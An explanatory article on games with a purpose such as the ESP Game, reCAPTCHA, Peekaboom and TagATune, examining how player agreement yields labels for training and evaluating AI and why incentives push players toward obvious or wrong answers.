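# Games with a purpose as a source of human labels for training and evaluating AI

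## What games with a purpose are and what AI developers need from labels

A game with a purpose produces useful answers to a task as a side effect of play. People play to win or pass the time, and their answers give the game's operators the names of objects in several hundred thousand photographs, or the words on a scanned page that software could not read. An answer attached to a particular item, such as a word for an image, is a label. The players are unpaid and no expert checks their answers, so most of these games accept an answer only when other players have also given it or confirmed it. Such an answer is player-verified. Whether player-verified answers are good enough to train or test AI systems depends on the game's design and on what the developer wants the labels for.

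### Human computation

Games with a purpose belong to a wider field called human computation. *Human Computation* (Law and von Ahn, 2011) defines computation as the mapping of an input to an output by an explicit, finite set of instructions, and human computation as computation that people carry out. A person who looks at a photograph and types "dog" is doing human computation. The definition excludes volunteers who lend their home computers' idle time to a search for alien radio signals, because the machines do all the work. Wikipedia is a borderline case because people do the thinking, but mostly nobody divides up the work and assigns the pieces, and Law and von Ahn treat that kind of explicit control as the field's defining feature.

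Before computers were machines, the word "computer" meant a person who calculated for a living. Three astronomers computed the path of Halley's Comet in 1758, and the Mathematical Tables Project of 1938 employed more than 450 people with no skill in mathematics. Human computers often worked from a sheet that set out every step. To catch mistakes, project leaders sometimes had two people do the same calculation independently and a third compare the results. Games with a purpose use much the same check, but with strangers on the internet instead of hired clerks.

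The internet made it possible to ask many more people for labels, but they need a reason to take part. Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, pays them. A website can also require visitors to complete the task before they enter, or a developer can turn the task into a game.

### From the ESP Game to reCAPTCHA

Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish of Carnegie Mellon University put the ESP Game online on 9 August 2003. Two strangers who cannot communicate see the same image and score when they type the same word. That word becomes a label for the image, though the players are never asked to describe it. *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (2004) reports that in the first four months, 13,630 people played and produced 1,271,451 labels for 293,760 images. Thirty-three of them each played more than 1,000 games, or over 50 hours.

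A pair of players produced 3.89 labels a minute on average. Von Ahn and Dabbish calculated from that rate that 5,000 people playing around the clock could put one label on each of the 425 million images then in Google's index within 31 days. The arithmetic is right, but it depends on keeping 5,000 people playing at all times. By July 2008, after almost five years, some 200,000 players had contributed a little over 50 million labels, fewer than one for every eight images in the old index.

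Google licensed the game and opened its own version, Google Image Labeler, on 31 August 2006 to improve image search. It closed this version in September 2011. In 2016 it reused the name for a simpler service, in which users pick a category and say whether each image belongs in it. Most of the original labels were unavailable to other researchers, who as of 2008 could access only about 60,000 of the labelled images.

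In spring 2008, Carnegie Mellon University presented four new games from von Ahn's group, all playable at gwap.com. In Matchin, players judged which of two images was more appealing. In Tag a Tune they described songs, in Verbosity they supplied common-sense facts, and in Squigl they traced the outlines of objects in photographs.

The group's most successful system, reCAPTCHA, was not a game. A CAPTCHA is the distorted text that a website makes visitors type to prove they are human. reCAPTCHA, a free service that Carnegie Mellon University described in 2007, replaced the artificial distortions with words from scanned books. Each visitor typed two words, and the system already had the correct answer for one of them. *reCAPTCHA* (2008), by von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues, reported that visitors to more than 40,000 websites had deciphered over 440 million words in the first year. Google bought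 the service in September 2009, according to EduTechWiki's *reCaptcha* (2013).

Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025), in *Economics of Sourcing Human Data*, credit games with a purpose with producing many high-quality labels, but write that the approach "did not endure over time". They know of no sustained effort to collect machine-learning data through games. The reCAPTCHA security check remains in wide use, although users report frustration with it. Its survival is weak evidence that the task appeals to people, since visitors must complete it to log in. Games have lasted better in the sciences, where Santy and colleagues point to Foldit, in which players fold proteins. Smaller labelling games also still appear occasionally. In *Night Knights*, a game for light-pollution research, about 1,000 players classified about 40,000 pictures in a couple of months, according to *Mutual Understanding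 between People and Systems via Neurosymbolic AI and Knowledge Graphs* (2025).

### Where labels enter AI work

The oldest use of labels is as examples to learn from. In supervised learning, a program receives many inputs with the right output for each, and developers adjust it until its own outputs come close to those. Such methods need many labels. For the 2010 round of a well-known image-recognition contest, the organisers supplied 1.2 million labelled training images. Law and von Ahn recount that several Mechanical Turk workers had checked each one for a small payment. The winning program sorted 200,000 photographs into 1,000 categories with 71.8 percent accuracy, so a game that got people to name objects was still clearly useful.

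Many outputs of a modern language model have no single right answer, so developers collect preference comparisons instead: a person sees two outputs and picks the better one. Developers train models towards the outputs that people prefer, and they also rank models this way. For *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), a study of models that write Basque, researchers opened such a comparison to any Basque speaker for 14 days. About 1,680 people took part and gave 12,890 preferences. To turn these into a ranking, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every competitor a strength *s* and sets the chance that a person prefers A to B at

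*s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B)).

If A has strength 3 and B has strength 1, people should pick A three times in four. The fitting procedure finds the strengths that make the observed choices most probable. In 2008, players of the game Matchin made the same sort of judgement about pictures, years before developers needed such judgements for chatbots.

Labels also serve as answer keys. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items, and a model's score on it is meaningful only if the key is right. Keys are wrong more often than one might hope, and not only when the labels are cheap. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real programming problems that developers long used to compare their models. According to 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese report on the data trade, OpenAI has stopped using it, and 59.4 percent of the 138 problems checked had substantial faults. The share may be different for the whole set.

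### Ground truth and two kinds of error

Measuring the accuracy of a set of labels requires ground truth, the answers that researchers treat as correct, usually because experts gave them or a physical test settled them. Ground truth can itself contain errors. To measure reCAPTCHA's accuracy, von Ahn and colleagues had two professionals transcribe 50 old newspaper articles, 24,080 words in all. reCAPTCHA got 216 words wrong, and the professional transcription contained 189 errors. The researchers found the professionals' errors only because they inspected every mismatch by hand. If they had trusted the professionals, they would have counted some of those errors against reCAPTCHA.

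A known-answer item is one whose correct answer the system already has. The operator mixes it in with the other items, unmarked, to test the player. Paid labelling platforms often call these gold or control items. One of the two words in a reCAPTCHA is a known-answer item, and a visitor who gets it right has probably made an honest attempt at the other word too.

Asking more people reduces random errors in labels, but not systematic errors, which many labellers share. Random errors, such as slips on the keyboard, are independent from one player to the next. Suppose that players choose between two answers and each is right 80 percent of the time, independently of the rest. A majority vote of five players is then wrong about 6 percent of the time, and a vote of fifteen about 0.4 percent. But if most people mistake a certain harmless fly for a wasp, so that only 20 percent of players name it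 correctly, a vote of five is wrong 94 percent of the time and a vote of fifteen almost always. Adding votes then makes the wrong label look more reliable. Agreement between players therefore protects well against carelessness but not against a common misconception. In Google's game, for example, two partners who both typed "Jupiter" under a picture of Saturn would have matched.

### Correct, new and honest

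People who praise or criticise player labels often have different virtues in mind. It helps to keep three of them apart.

A label is *correct* if it agrees with the truth about the item, or in practice with the ground truth.

A label is *new* if it gives the developer information that the existing labels did not. Weber, Robertson and Vojnovic argue in *Rethinking the ESP Game* (2009) that the game encourages obvious words, which a statistical model can often deduce from the labels an image already has. If such a model assigns the next label a probability *p*, the label carries −log₂ *p* bits of information. Two words may both be correct, but one with a probability of 0.9 carries about 0.15 bits, while one with a probability of 0.01 carries about 6.6.

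A label is *honest* if the player looked at the item and reported what they thought the answer was. In the first months of Google Image Labeler, some players entered dishonest labels, which were nearly always wrong. Some typed words such as "carcinoma", "abrasives" and "googley" for any picture to amuse themselves, and others who saw this joined in to collect the points.

Any of the three can be missing while the others are present. A player who honestly mistakes Saturn for Jupiter gives a wrong label. Someone who types "man" under every photograph without looking will be right fairly often, but the correct labels will seldom be new. A labeller who pastes in a chatbot's answer may give a correct and even unexpected label without having looked at anything. Honesty still matters in that case, mostly because agreement is evidence only when each labeller has looked, and two who consulted the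 same chatbot have given only one opinion between them.

How much each property matters depends on how the labels will be used. An answer key has to be correct, but half its answers can be obvious. A training set benefits from new labels and may tolerate some errors. In preference comparisons, correct and honest answers are nearly the same. If the developer wants to know which of two jokes a person finds funnier, an honest answer is the correct one. The ESP Game can discourage honest answers because it rewards players for predicting what a stranger will type. A player who recognises a Weimaraner but types "dog", expecting their partner to do the same, has looked carefully but hasn't given the answer they think is best.

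### What models now do, and what developers still buy

Much of the work von Ahn designed his systems to do no longer needs people. Commercial chatbots routinely name the objects in ordinary photographs and read printed pages. *Are Large Language Models the future crowd workers of Linguistics?* (2025) cites several studies in which language models matched or surpassed paid crowd workers on text tasks. They did so mostly on labelling tasks, and much less often on writing or complex judgement.

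The market for human data has still grown. Mercor, an American company that sells training data to AI developers, says it pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). 硅星人 describes a shift from tagging pictures and text to supplying whole tasks, simulated workplaces in which a model can attempt them, and programs or rules that verify the result. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a report on the people who do this work, explains the reason for the shift. A computer can check automatically whether code runs, so models could improve at programming by trial and error, but no such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement. Developers therefore pay professionals to write model answers and detailed grading criteria. One project in the report involved several hundred people, and each task took hours. Other contractors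 rate chatbots' conversations with real users, for instance on whether the tone was suitable.

Little of this would fit into a two-and-a-half-minute game between strangers. Writing the grading criteria for a legal brief requires a lawyer, and few lawyers would do it for points. Ratings and preference comparisons would suit a game better, since they are short and don't always require an expert. Developers also have a new reason to want players, because paid annotators have begun to use chatbots for their tasks, so a developer who pays for human judgements may get a chatbot's output instead. Santy and colleagues think that people who enjoy a task have less reason to use chatbots for it. They base this on psychological research into rewards and on examples such as Wikipedia, not on a trial comparing players' labels with paid workers' labels.

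At least one recent evaluation uses answers that people gave for fun. *Cards Against LLMs* (2026) tests language models on rounds from the online version of *Cards Against Humanity*, a party game in which players complete a prompt with the funniest card available. The models choose from the same cards, and the human choices come from players rather than recruited annotators.

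## How a match between two players becomes a label

### One round of the ESP Game

The ESP Game's server starts new games only every 30 seconds and randomly pairs the players who have arrived since the last start, so two friends who log in together cannot count on being paired. Partners cannot communicate. They see the same 15 images, one at a time, and have two and a half minutes to get through as many as they can.

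The players type guesses of up to 13 characters for each image, and neither can see the other's guesses. They match as soon as both have typed the same word, even at different moments. In an example from von Ahn and Dabbish, one player types "purse", "bag" and "brown", the other types "handbag" and then "purse", and "purse" becomes the label. Each match earns both players points, and matching on all 15 images earns a large bonus. The players can pass on a difficult image, but only if both press the pass button. Designers call scoring by matching answers "output agreement".

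The word then becomes a taboo word for that image. The next pair to get the image sees it on a list and may not type it, its singular or plural, or any phrase that contains it. Each new match adds a word to the list, up to six. Von Ahn and Dabbish added the rule because first matches tend to be general words such as "man" or "picture", and they wanted later pairs to find something more specific. When pairs keep passing on an image, the server withdraws it for several months.

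An operator can require several pairs to agree on a word before the system accepts it. Von Ahn and Dabbish call the required number the good label threshold. They mention values from 1 to 40, but they ran the game with a threshold of 1, so a single match both attached a word to an image and banned later pairs from typing it for that image. Those pairs therefore could not confirm the word. An operator who wants confirmation has to delay the ban, and will collect fewer different words in the same time.

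When only one person wants to play, the server replays the guesses someone made in an earlier game, with the original timing, in place of a live partner. If the player and the recording match on the word the original pair agreed on, the operator has more reason to trust that word. If they match on a different word, the image gains a new label.

### Keeping partners from colluding

A match is evidence about the image only if the partners have nothing but the image in common. Two players who had agreed to type "a" every time would match on every image. Random pairing makes such agreements difficult. To make it harder for one person to play as both partners, the server does not pair players with the same IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection.

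A cheating strategy posted on a popular website is more dangerous, because strangers could follow it. Von Ahn and Dabbish proposed watching for a sharp fall in the average time that pairs take to match. The operator could then pair many players with recordings of guesses made before the strategy spread. The two also proposed banning a word for the rest of the session once a pair had matched on it, so that typing "a" for every image would work only once. Cheats could get around this by typing "one" for the first image, "two" for the second and so on. The game's threshold was 1, so a single cheating pair could make "one" a label. With a higher threshold, several cheating pairs would have to get the same image first by chance.

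In Google's version, players could pick up a bad strategy without a website because they could see their partner's guesses after the game. This is how "carcinoma" and the other nonsense words spread.

### What one match proves

Suppose that an item has one right answer, that each player gives it with probability *p*, and that players make their mistakes independently. Both are right with probability *p*². Both are wrong with probability (1 − *p*)², but they then match only if their wrong answers coincide. Call the chance of that *c*. Among all matches, the share that are right is

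P(right given match) = *p*² / (*p*² + (1 − *p*)²*c*).

If each player is right 80 percent of the time, a match is right 99.4 percent of the time when *c* is 0.1 and 94.1 percent when *c* is 1. A yes/no question has a *c* of 1 because there is only one wrong answer.

| Player accuracy *p* | *c* = 0.01 | *c* = 0.1 | *c* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 99.99% | 99.9% | 98.8% |
| 0.8 | 99.9% | 99.4% | 94.1% |
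| 0.5 | 99.0% | 90.9% | 50.0% |
| 0.2 | 86.2% | 38.5% | 5.9% |

When players type freely, a match is strong evidence that the label is right, because two players who are both wrong will seldom type the same wrong word. If the chance of that, *c*, is 0.01, then 99 percent of matches are right even when each player is right only half the time. But rounds without a match yield no label. With *c* at 0.1, players with an accuracy of 0.8 match on 64 percent of items, and players with an accuracy of 0.5 match on about 28 percent.

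The ESP Game departs from these assumptions. An image usually has many right labels, and players type several guesses, so wrong words have more chances to match. Wrong answers also tend to cluster. If nearly everyone who misidentifies Saturn calls it Jupiter, then *c* is close to 1 for that picture, however large the vocabulary. Accuracy also varies between items, so players who are right 80 percent of the time overall may belong in the table's bottom row for a particular picture. Finally, a program that never saw the images could match human players by using the taboo list to predict their words, so a match does not prove that both players looked at the image.

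### More pairs, and yes/no questions

In 2008 the ESP Game's designers claimed that if a game accepts an answer only after *n* pairs have entered it, and each pair is right with a probability of at least one half, then the answer is right with a probability of at least 1 − (1/2)^*n*. For five pairs, that minimum is about 96.9 percent.

The guarantee is false as stated. The probability that *n* independent pairs are all wrong is at most (1/2)^*n* before anybody has answered. Once all the pairs have given the same answer, the chance that it is correct depends on how likely they were to be all right compared with all wrong in the same way. Suppose both answers to a yes/no question are equally likely beforehand, and each pair answers by tossing a coin. Each pair is then right exactly half the time, which meets the guarantee's condition. But all *n* pairs are right with probability (1/2)^*n* and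 all wrong with the same probability, so their agreement gives no information about the correct answer, however large *n* is.

The guarantee holds under a somewhat stronger condition. On a yes/no question, the promised figure is correct for every *n* if each pair is right at least two times in three. Five such pairs that agree are right with a probability of 32/33, or 97.0 percent. If pairs are right only half the time, the figure still holds if there are at least three possible wrong answers and all are equally common. In both cases, the pairs must also make their mistakes independently. The designers meant to establish the one-half figure by testing players on items with known answers, but such a test measures accuracy across many items, while the guarantee depends on accuracy on the item being labeled.

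The ESP Game's rules also work badly for yes/no questions. Yu and Yan give the example of sorting photographs into cats and dogs in *Security Design in Human Computation Games*. Because the game accepts a match at any point while the image is on the screen, two players are certain to match if one types both words and the other types either. The taboo rule would normally ban the right word first, leaving the next pair with only the wrong one. A fall in response times wouldn't expose cheating, since honest players need no time to think either.

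Yu and Yan's game *Cat or Dog* discourages careless answers by having two teams of two compete, with one key press per player for each picture. The first team to agree wins the round, but a team that disagrees first loses it. A pair that always pressed "c" would never disagree, so the game also includes pictures whose answers are already known.

Law and von Ahn describe the same weakness in games for checking facts, where partners can collect every point by always answering "true". Their example of a remedy is *Polarity*, which gives the partners opposite tasks. One player selects the tags that describe, say, carnivores, and the other selects the tags that don't. Their joint score is the number of tags one selects multiplied by the number the other selects. They incur a penalty if any tag appears in both selections, so two players who select everything lose points.

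### What the 2004 tests showed

Von Ahn and Dabbish tested the ESP Game's labels in three ways. First, they randomly picked ten labels, including "car", "stamp", "smiling" and "Witherspoon", from those attached to more than eight images. They searched for each label and found that every image returned fitted it.

For the second test, 15 people who had not played during the trial typed the six words they thought best described each of 20 images. For every image, their three most common words were among the game's labels. At least five of the game's six labels for each image were also among the words they typed. That second result is less impressive than it sounds, because 15 people typing six words each produce 90 words per image, any of which could match a label.

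In the third test, another 15 people saw 20 images, each with the first six words players had matched on. On average, they would have used 5.1 of the six words, or 85 percent, to describe the image to somebody who couldn't see it. They thought an average of 0.1 words per image, or 1.7 percent, had nothing to do with the image.

The 20 images had only 120 labels in total, so 1.7 percent is about two bad labels. Even if the 120 labels had been independent random draws, the true share of bad labels could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 6 percent. Using 15 raters makes the ratings of those labels more stable but does not increase the number of labels sampled.

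The choice of images is a bigger problem. Von Ahn and Dabbish drew them from the first 1,023 images to receive more than five labels, about 0.3 percent of the 350,000 in the game. Pairs of players had repeatedly found something to agree on in these images. Images that players kept passing on, or that had only a single odd label, could not be chosen. Even after four months, the average labelled image had only 4.3 labels, too few to qualify.

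The questions put to the raters were also lenient. "Jupiter" has something to do with a picture of Saturn, and a rater who cannot tell the planets apart might well call it useful. The test does show that matches on easily described pictures were seldom nonsense. That was valuable for image search in 2004, when search engines relied on file names and nearby text, and von Ahn and Dabbish expected an improvement even if some labels were meaningless. But the test does not give an error rate for the whole collection. It also cannot show how much the matching rule contributed, because nobody rated the guesses that failed to match.

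### Games in which the partner needs the answer

A label such as "dog" does not show a vision program which part of the picture is the dog. *Peekaboom*, by von Ahn, Liu and Blum, collects this information through a two-player game that uses images and labels from the ESP Game. One player, Boom, sees the picture and the word, while the other, Peek, starts with a blank screen and has to guess the word. Each click by Boom uncovers a circle of the picture with a radius of 20 pixels. Boom can also mark Peek's guesses as hot or cold and send a ripple, or "ping", to a particular spot, which helps if the word is "trunk" and Peek keeps typing "elephant". Both players score when Peek gets the word, and they then swap roles.

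*Peekaboom* is an inversion-problem game, in which a describer turns a secret input into clues and a guesser works back from the clues to the input. The describer, Boom, uncovers parts of a picture so that the guesser, Peek, can guess the word that the ESP Game gave it as a label. Boom has reason to uncover the right part, because Peek can hardly get "dog" from a patch of lawn. With the clock running, Boom also has little reason to uncover more than Peek needs. The server already holds the word and can check Peek's guess at once, so the new information is in Boom's clicks. If the ESP Game's label was wrong, many pairs will pass, and the operator can drop it.

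Von Ahn and colleagues checked the results on 50 pictures in which the word referred to a single object. They computed a box around the pixels that at least two players had uncovered and compared it with a box that a volunteer had drawn. The overlap (the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover) averaged 0.754, with a low of 0.552. Four volunteers had drawn a box for each picture, but the researchers did not report how well they agreed with one another, so it is hard to tell whether 0.754 is as high as the overlap between two people's boxes. In a separate test, three raters judged all 50 pings to be inside the object, though a sample that small is still compatible with a true error rate of nearly 6 percent.

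*Verbosity* uses the same template to collect common-sense facts. The describer gets a secret word such as "crown" and offers clues such as "it is a kind of hat". Law and von Ahn report that some describers instead gave the number of letters or a word that sounded like the secret word. Such clues may be true and help the guesser, but they are not common-sense facts, so the operators had to do a lot of filtering. A correct guess is good evidence that the clues were helpful, but the developer wanted to know whether they were common-sense facts.

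Labeling sounds required a different game. The first version of *TagATune* used output agreement, and players passed 36 percent of the time. Law and von Ahn explain in *Input-Agreement* that there are too many ways to describe a sound. One player would type "cars on a street" and the other "traffic", and neither would score. In the version released in May 2008, each player hears a clip, which may or may not be the same as their partner's, and can see both players' tags. Each then votes "same" or "different", and they score only if both are correct. Players passed on 0.5 percent of rounds in this version.

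This design is called input agreement. A player who enters misleading tags hurts their own score, because the partner needs those tags to vote correctly. The game has to be cooperative, since a player trying to beat the partner would gain by lying. Players gain nothing by agreeing in advance to type the same word, because that word doesn't reveal whether their clips are the same. A pair that always votes "same" scores only in rounds where the clips match.

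*TagATune* still uses agreement, but only after play. Law and von Ahn counted a tag as verified if at least two players had entered it for the same clip. They then had Mechanical Turk workers rate the tags of 20 clips and kept the answers of the 80 workers who had spent enough time to listen to everything. These workers found 78 percent of the verified tags useful and 17 percent unrelated to the music, compared with 52 percent and 37 percent of the tags that only one player had entered. The 2004 test lacked such a comparison. This one suggests that agreement improves labels considerably, although the sample is again small and includes only clips with at least five verified tags.

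Law and von Ahn attribute most of the 17 percent to words such as "same" and "diff", which players used to tell each other how they meant to vote. Players had typed "diff" more than 11,000 times, and the researchers deliberately left such words in the test. These words are easy to filter out, but they show that two players can agree on a word that doesn't describe the item. Partners also see each other's tags, so the second player to enter a word may only be copying the first. Agreement between players from different rounds is better evidence that a word describes the item.

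### Labels per hour of play

Operators also need to know how many labels a game will yield. *Throughput* is the average number of items players solve per human-hour. *Average lifetime play* is the total time each person spends on the game, averaged over all players. Multiplying the two gives the *expected contribution*, the total number of items an average player will solve.

The ESP Game's designers published a throughput of 233 labels per human-hour and an average lifetime play of 91 minutes, which gives an expected contribution of about 353 labels per player. For live pairs, this throughput is double the correct figure. In 2004 a pair produced 3.89 labels a minute, or 233 an hour, but a pair that plays for an hour uses two human-hours. The correct throughput is about 117 labels per human-hour, and the expected contribution is about 177 labels. The 2004 estimate that 5,000 people could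 label Google's index in 31 days does not contain this mistake because it was calculated for 2,500 pairs.

The totals for July 2008 give a rate between the two figures. Fifty million labels from 200,000 players is 250 labels per player, or about 165 per human-hour if the average player spent 91 minutes on the game. Recorded partners may explain part of the difference, because someone playing against a recording can produce labels without taking up a second person's time.

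An average also hides how much playing time varies. Individual players spent between three minutes and 420 hours on *TagATune*. If a few enthusiasts supply a large share of the labels, their habits and mistakes will appear throughout the data, and two pairs that agree may share a player.

Throughput doesn't measure label quality, and it is highest when players keep entering the words that are easiest to match. If an operator requires three pairs of players to agree on a label instead of one, the game will produce at most a third as many labels per hour, though each will have more support. Taboo words can also lower throughput, because players take longer to match when they can't use the first words that come to mind.

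## Why players who want to match give obvious answers

Von Ahn and Dabbish accepted that taboo words would slow the ESP Game down because they expected more specific labels. The gain in specificity was smaller than they hoped. Players who want to match have good reason to type the next most obvious word, and a computer can often guess that word from the taboo list alone.

### A program that played without seeing the image

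Weber and colleagues wrote a program that played Google's version of the game with ordinary human partners. It read the taboo words and ignored the picture. Over 205 games, it matched its partner on 69 percent of 1,335 images, and on 81 percent of the 1,105 images that had at least one taboo word. These figures imply that it matched on only about one in ten of the 230 images without taboo words, where it could do little more than type the most common labels in the game.

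To choose a word, the program started from how often each word had served as a label in past games. It then adjusted that figure for every taboo word on the list. For a candidate word *t* and a taboo list *T*,

*P*(*t* comes next, given *T*) ∝ *P*(*t*) × ∏ *P*(*s* | *t*),

where the product runs over the taboo words *s*, and *P*(*s* | *t*) is the share of images labelled *t* on which *s* had come earlier. With "car" and "suv" on the list, the program typed "wheels", "vehicle" and "truck", and its partner had typed "truck" too.

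Statisticians call this a naive Bayes model. It treats the taboo words as unrelated once *t* is fixed, which is plainly false of "sky" and "clouds". Weber and colleagues also blended each *P*(*s* | *t*) with the overall frequency of *s*, so that a pairing missing from the data would not get a probability of zero. They gave the overall frequency 85 percent of the weight. The model was crude, and a better one would presumably have matched more often.

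When the program matched its human partner, the matching word was on average between the second and third that the human had typed, so its success did not depend on partners typing long lists. Weber and colleagues do not report how often two humans matched on the same images, so it is unclear whether the program matched less often than a person would, or by how much.

The labels were mostly right, since a person who had seen the picture also typed them, but they added little information. In a collection of about 14,500 labelled images, 81 percent of those labelled "guy" also had the label "man", and 68 percent of those labelled "clouds" also had "sky". The taboo rule blocks plurals but not synonyms. More than a tenth of all taboo words were colours, which a computer can detect from the pixels.

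With *p* taken from the program's own model, the first label on an image carried 9.2 bits on average and the fifth carried 7.5. If labels were unrelated to one another, each would have carried about 9.3. A probability of about 1 in 180 corresponds to 7.5 bits, so nobody could have predicted even the fifth label with any confidence. Matching is much easier than predicting, because the program typed about four words per image, its partner typed several, and any overlap counted. Only 17 percent of the program's words produced a match.

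Players also had more informative words to offer. Their first guess at an image carried 8.7 bits of information on average, their third 10.0, and guesses from the fifth onwards 11.7. Some of that rise probably comes from misspellings and mistakes, which are also hard to predict. Only matched words become labels, and a round ends at the first match, often before the players get to their rarer words.

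### Why thinking harder does not pay

Jain and Parkes (2013), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the ESP Game*, model play on a single image. Each image has a set of relevant words, ranked by how common they are in English. Each player first chooses a low or high level of effort. At low effort, a player thinks only of the more common words in the set, while at high effort any word in the set may come to mind. The words a player thinks of are random, but common words are more likely at either level. Each player then chooses the order in which to type their words. Neither player knows the other's effort level or which words the other has thought of, and the round ends with the first word that both have typed.

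The original game awards the same points for any word and puts players under time pressure, so Jain and Parkes begin with players who care only about matching early. They look for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player would gain by changing alone. Whatever the frequencies of the words, it is an equilibrium for both players to make a low effort and type the most common words first. If the words are not all equally common, a player who switched strategies alone would be worse off. Low effort is the best response even to a partner who makes a high effort and types common words first.

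An example with one guess per player, simpler than Jain and Parkes's model, shows why players choose common words. Suppose three words fit a picture, "bird", "brown" and "woodcock", with frequencies in the ratio 6 : 3 : 2. Low-effort players think only of the first two, while high-effort players think of all three. With a low-effort partner, a low-effort player matches 56 percent of the time and a high-effort player 45 percent. With a high-effort partner, they match 45 and 40 percent of the time. A player who guesses "woodcock" would have been more likely to match with "bird". Jain and Parkes's model includes no penalty for effort, so its players settle on common words even if they don't mind thinking.

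Now suppose players want to match on the rarest word they can and don't care how long it takes, perhaps because the operator awards more points for rare words and allows more time. If both players make the same effort, typing the rarest words first is an equilibrium, so two players who share several words will match on the rarest of them instead of the most common.

Effort is harder to change because low effort remains an equilibrium under the new preferences. However many points "woodcock" is worth, a player can't earn them if their partner never thinks of the word. High effort becomes a second equilibrium if the points rise fast enough to make up for the falling chance of a match. In English, the tenth most common word is roughly a tenth as common as the first. For frequencies like these, Jain and Parkes prove that equal steps are enough, with one point for the most common word, two for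 the next, and so on.

The three words above follow that pattern. If they earn one, two and three points, each is worth the same on average against a high-effort partner, so a player has no reason to avoid "woodcock". But two low-effort players average 0.67 points per guess and two high-effort players only 0.55, so both still do better if both make a low effort. If "woodcock" earns ten points, two high-effort players average 0.78. Even then, a player whose partner makes a low effort has no reason to switch to high effort.

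The operator would also need a ranking of the relevant words before anybody had supplied them. Jain and Parkes suggest awarding some points immediately and adding more as later games reveal further words. Their 2008 paper, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Games with a Purpose*, presented an earlier version of the model and left taboo words for future work. The 2013 model still omits them. A taboo list removes words from the top of the ranking, but the same reasoning should apply to the words that remain, and that fits what Weber and colleagues found.

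### What agreement can draw out of players

Waggoner and Chen (2014), in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, drop the assumptions about effort and vocabulary and study every game that rewards two players for agreeing. In their example, a player who recognises a woodcock in a picture may still type "bird", because the partner may not know the species.

Something is common knowledge between two players if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Waggoner and Chen represent a player's knowledge as a division of all possible situations into groups. The player knows which group the true situation belongs to but can't distinguish the situations within it. If Amanda can tell woodcocks from other birds, while Ben can only tell birds from other things, Amanda's groups are "woodcock", "other bird" and "not a bird", and Ben's are "bird" and "not a bird". Their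 common knowledge is the most detailed division for which both players always know the correct group, which here is Ben's.

Waggoner and Chen prove that any game that rewards players more the closer their answers are has an equilibrium in which both give the correct answer according to their common knowledge. Both players work from the same information, so they always give the same answer, and either would lose by giving a different one, which makes the equilibrium strict. The theorem holds for any question and any pattern of knowledge. So if everyone can tell dogs from cats, and everyone knows this, players have a reason to give the correct label.

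Two players can both know a word without it being common knowledge between them. If the server pairs two birdwatchers, both recognise the woodcock, but neither knows that the other is a birdwatcher, so "bird" remains the safer answer.

No payment rule can guarantee a strict equilibrium with more specific answers unless someone checks the answers or the operator assumes something about what players know. *Information Elicitation Sans Verification* (Waggoner and Chen, 2013) proves a version of this by imagining one expert among players who cannot tell any of the items apart. Those players answer the same way whatever the item is. The expert's pay depends only on the answers, so the same answer pays best for every item, and the expert has no reason to distinguish between items.

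Almost every payment rule of this kind also has an equilibrium in which the answers have nothing to do with the item, as when everybody types "a". The 2013 paper mentions two common remedies. One is to make honest answers the obvious ones to settle on, as the ESP Game does by pairing strangers who have only the image in common. The other is to check a small share of the answers. Mixing in trusted players who always answer properly combines the two.

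### How two players can settle on the wrong answer

Players who reason carefully about each other may fail to reach the common-knowledge equilibrium. Waggoner and Chen prove this with an abstract case of three possible situations, which is easier to follow with birds as the example.

An expert and a beginner see the same picture, answer "snipe" or "woodcock", and score only if they agree. Forty percent of the pictures show snipe, 35 percent show woodcock that the beginner can't tell from snipe, and 25 percent show woodcock that the beginner recognises. The expert always knows the species but can't tell which woodcocks the beginner will recognise.

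| Picture | Share | Honest expert | Honest beginner | Expert's best reply to an honest beginner | Beginner's best reply to that |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snipe | 40% | snipe | snipe | snipe | snipe |
| Unclear woodcock | 35% | woodcock | snipe | snipe | snipe |
| Clear woodcock | 25% | woodcock | woodcock | snipe | snipe |
| Answers that are right | | 100% | 65% | 40% | 40% |

An honest beginner answers "snipe" for the pictures that could be either bird, because 40 out of every 75 of them are snipe. An expert who sees a woodcock can work out that the beginner will call it a snipe 35 times in 60, so the expert answers "snipe" as well, and now gives that answer for every picture. A beginner who foresees this also answers "snipe" every time, even for a woodcock that both players recognise with certainty, and neither player can then gain by changing strategy alone.

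The players' answers are right 40 percent of the time, while an operator who discarded them and labeled every picture "woodcock" would be right 60 percent of the time. "Woodcock" is the common-knowledge answer, because no distinction between the pictures is common knowledge between these two players. So even in the better equilibrium, the players give the same answer for every picture, which provides no information about any particular one. The operator would see perfect agreement in both equilibria.

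Waggoner and Chen also describe how to build versions in which the players settle on an answer that is almost always wrong. They do not claim that real players reason this way, and few people would follow the chain of reasoning far in a two-and-a-half-minute game. But in this case, a single step is enough for the answers to no longer reflect what the expert knows.

Players' answers to numerical questions are more predictable. Suppose players estimate the number of cells in a microscope image and lose points according to the squared difference between their estimates. The same chain of reasoning then always leads them to the average count given their common knowledge. But if nothing about the particular image is common knowledge, they will give the average count for all images.

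When labels need expertise, rewarding players for agreeing with a random partner encourages experts to answer more like a less expert player would. An operator who wants species names will collect "bird" if players can give a vaguer word, and beginners' mistakes if they have to choose between species. Adding pairs does not help, because the experts in those pairs have the same incentive. The operator also cannot identify experts by how often they agree with others, because an honest expert among many beginners will often disagree with them.

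### Paying for less obvious words

Google tried to discourage obvious answers by awarding between 50 and 150 points for a match, with more for more specific words. This barely changed which word was best to enter. Weber and colleagues set their program to maximize either the number of matches or the score, and in 95 percent of cases both settings produced the same first word.

They proposed awarding −log₂ *p* points for a label instead, where *p* is the probability their model gave it. "Red" would earn little on an image already labelled "sunset" and "sky", and more on one labelled "face" and "nose". Players could truthfully be told that they were trying to outwit a machine.

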